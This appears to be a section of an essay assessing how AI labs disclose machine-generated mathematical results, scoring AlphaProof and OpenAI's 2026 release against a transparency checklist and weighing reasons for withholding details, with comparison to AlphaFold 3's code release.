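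OpenAI disagrees with the declaration about credit. It wrote in August that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how the result came about, although the company took responsibility for correctness. Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters less than it seems for a reader who wants evidence. A paper can name the people who answer for it and also state that a machine produced the argument, and it would mislead readers if it gave only the names.

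### Scoring AlphaProof and OpenAI's October release

The next table applies the Advisory Group's ten items to AlphaProof at two dates and to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. The row on what people did comes from the checklist of Jiang and colleagues. The last row, a full description of the system's design and training, is on neither list, but is included because the claim about the stated method depends on it. The scores ignore challenge files because few people used comparator before 2026.

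| Item | AlphaProof, July 2024 | AlphaProof, after November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly |
| Readable proof | Partly: comments on the Lean code | Partly | Partly |
| Outside repository | No | Yes: a journal | No |
| Model's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts | Partly: the formal statements | Partly | Partly: 10 results |
| Summary of reasoning | No | No | Partly: 10 results |
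| Time and cost | Partly: rough times | Partly: computing budgets on test sets | Partly: an average |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Partly: under half of the papers |
| Choice of problems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of failures | Yes: two of five | Yes | Yes: about 3,600 of 4,000 |
| What people did | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Design and training | Outline | Detailed, but no weights or runnable code | No |

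Some of these scores are debatable. I count the formal statement given to AlphaProof as its prompt, and a log of its search would be the closest equivalent to a summary of reasoning. I scored OpenAI "partly" for citations and readable proofs because it promised to improve both in future releases. It published the papers in its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions, and was still exploring alternatives hosted by the community. On the human contribution, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This describes the prompting but not how people sorted and checked the output.

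DeepMind's 2024 outline of AlphaProof disclosed little, but it does better on the group's list than OpenAI's much larger release, mostly because of the IMO. The IMO's organizers chose the problems and everybody could count the failures, so DeepMind earned two good scores without publishing anything extra. OpenAI had to explain how its problems were chosen and report its failures itself, and it reported only the failures.

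The *Nature* article hardly changes AlphaProof's score, because it mostly describes design and training, which the group does not cover. Adding the rows into a single grade would therefore be a mistake, since someone who wants to use a theorem needs the formal proof and someone who wants to build a prover needs the last row.

A score for a whole release can also mislead about a single result. For example, OpenAI's average computing time does not apply to its result on the zeta function. For some results, OpenAI did better than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe notes in the repository that list which theorems the Lean code covers. According to the note on Mahler's conjecture, which concerns the volumes of convex shapes, the code includes selected geometric bounds but not the related inequalities about functions. Under their checklist, laboratories should report such differences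 between a paper and its formal proof.

OpenAI could have improved several scores in an afternoon by naming the model, publishing the list of 4,000 problems and explaining who compiled it. None of that would have revealed to competitors how the model works.

### Do the reasons for withholding cover the missing items?

Competition is a good reason to withhold some details. Training a model costs a great deal, and a rival who knew the design, training data and settings could save much of that expense. Other companies can also train their own models on full records of a model's reasoning. The Advisory Group's list already allows for this, since it asks only for a summary. But competition is not a good reason to omit the list of problems or the number of false proofs. A rival might learn from them that the model is weak in some subject, which a laboratory may well want to hide, but readers need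 to know about that weakness.

Where evidence really is sensitive, a laboratory could show it to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. These reviewers could read a run's logs and confirm how long it took and what people contributed, without publishing the settings. Such agreements can also hide too much, as Epoch's contract for FrontierMath did by keeping OpenAI's funding secret. Reviewers should therefore be free to publish their verdict, even if it is unfavourable, and the terms under which they worked.

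The cost of preparing a release is a weaker reason to withhold material, at least for a large company. It is a better reason for a small university team. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. If a literature search for each paper cost the same amount, searches for all 722 papers would cost between $72,000 and $722,000. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes work alone. Formalizing a long proof can cost much more than a search, but the Advisory Group makes an allowance here too by accepting partly formal proofs.

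Fear of misuse is mainly a reason to withhold the model. A system that can solve hard problems in mathematics may also be able to break encryption, and anyone with the weights can remove restrictions on its use. Occasionally the theorem itself could be dangerous. OpenAI notes that its result on the closest vector problem is related to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. That result shows that a problem is hard, so it doesn't help an attacker. But a fast algorithm for such a problem might expose people's data, and its discoverer would have good reason to warn those affected before publishing it. Revealing that a model failed on 3,600 problems, or how many chips AlphaProof used on an olympiad problem, creates no such danger.

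The risk of leaking test problems is a good reason to restrict the release of solutions, but only for problems that people still use as tests. DeepMind released AlphaProof's Putnam proofs only as a PDF for this reason. The reason no longer applies once people stop using the problems as tests, and until then an outside organization can hold the solutions and check the score. It hardly applies to open research problems, because a laboratory that solves one wants to publish the proof, and there is no solution to leak if it fails.

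The last reason, unfinished work, can explain withholding everything for a while. Writing and review surely took some of the sixteen months before the *Nature* article, but the running times and the list of human interventions were available when the run ended. OpenAI showed with First Proof that a laboratory need not wait for a tidy experiment to share such details. It disclosed how people had helped, even though it called its own process "not as clean as we would like".

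Work that is too unfinished to show may also be too unfinished to announce. The best reason to announce early is to warn mathematicians, and OpenAI's September post mentions discussions about how to prepare the field for rapid progress. A student who has spent two years on a problem would want to know that a model has solved it. But an announcement of more than 100 unspecified solutions doesn't tell the student whether that problem is among them, so it causes alarm without helping anyone plan. OpenAI published its results fifteen days later, so the delay probably did little harm.

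### AlphaFold 3 and the journals' rules

A journal has more power than an advisory group because it can refuse to publish. *Nature* normally expects researchers to share the code behind their main claims, but its editors can allow exceptions. In May 2024 it published an article on AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Instead of code, the article came with pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that people can read but a computer cannot run. Scientists could use the program only through a website, which limited their daily use and the molecules they could study.

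More than a thousand researchers signed an open letter of protest. *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that much private research never appears in journals and that journals should encourage companies to submit it. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024, for non-commercial use. Academics could request the weights. By then, several other groups had built similar programs from the published description.

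Organized protest can evidently change what a company releases. A company with commercial plans also has options between full secrecy and full openness, since a licence can let academics test a program without letting rivals sell it. The replicas are evidence that the description was good enough to rebuild something like the original, which is the best test of a stated method.

The case for demanding code was stronger for AlphaFold 3 than for AlphaProof's theorems. A predicted structure may be wrong, and checking it can take months in a laboratory, so other scientists needed the program to find out how far to trust its predictions. A reader with Lean can check a formal proof in minutes. But nobody can confirm AlphaProof's success rates on hundreds of old problems without running the system, so the case for code is as strong there as it was for AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published those rates in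 November 2025, eighteen months after AlphaFold 3, again without code that others could run. A journal that keeps making such exceptions could at least require that an independent group repeat a sample of the runs on the company's machines.

### What disclosure would not change

A company that filled in every line of both lists would still decide which problems to attack, when to release the answers and who could use the model. Many critics care more about these decisions than about missing prompts. The *Leiden Declaration* warns that mathematicians may lose control over the direction of their subject, as questions become attractive because a machine can answer them. It also says that understanding a proof should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. Machine proofs literally meet this standard, since anyone may read them, but a reader may need the company's model to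 understand one that is thousands of pages long.

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further, accusing OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the Advisory Group's position and rejecting the "publication model" itself. The Association was right on the first point, because OpenAI had not followed the request that preceded all the group's recommendations, although it wrote that it had drawn on them.

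The company's stated reason is that it considers it important "to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences" in order to develop better tools for those fields. It also wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly. One objection is that a company can measure a model on problems whose solutions exist but are unpublished, as First Proof does, without taking open problems away from the people working on them. This objection has weakened since February 2026, because a system built on a public OpenAI model solved nine of First Proof's ten problems in October. Such tests may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, while open problems remain hard. But a company can test a model on open problems without keeping it closed for long after it has the answers.

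Individual employees have defended the work on other grounds. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody understands the new proofs, but it does not address who controls the systems that produce them.

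Wider access would address part of that complaint. In a Mathstodon post, Capucci (2026) summarized the Advisory Group as arguing that laboratories would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but the offer did not include the internal model behind the October results. If OpenAI releases that model, outsiders will be able to measure its failure rate themselves, and several missing items on the list will matter less. The company will still set the price and terms, and can withdraw the model.

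Some mathematicians therefore want institutions of their own. The *Leiden Declaration* calls for public computing centres and for research laboratories independent of industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians from universities, government and companies met in October, favours partnerships with industry, provided that the mathematical community guides them. To work independently, a university would first need a model as good as OpenAI's, which computing time alone does not provide. It could afford the computing for ordinary problems, at a few hundred dollars per result. The Navier–Stokes project used far more computing. Jiang and colleagues cite a record of about 10,000 agents working at once and 130 billion tokens of output.
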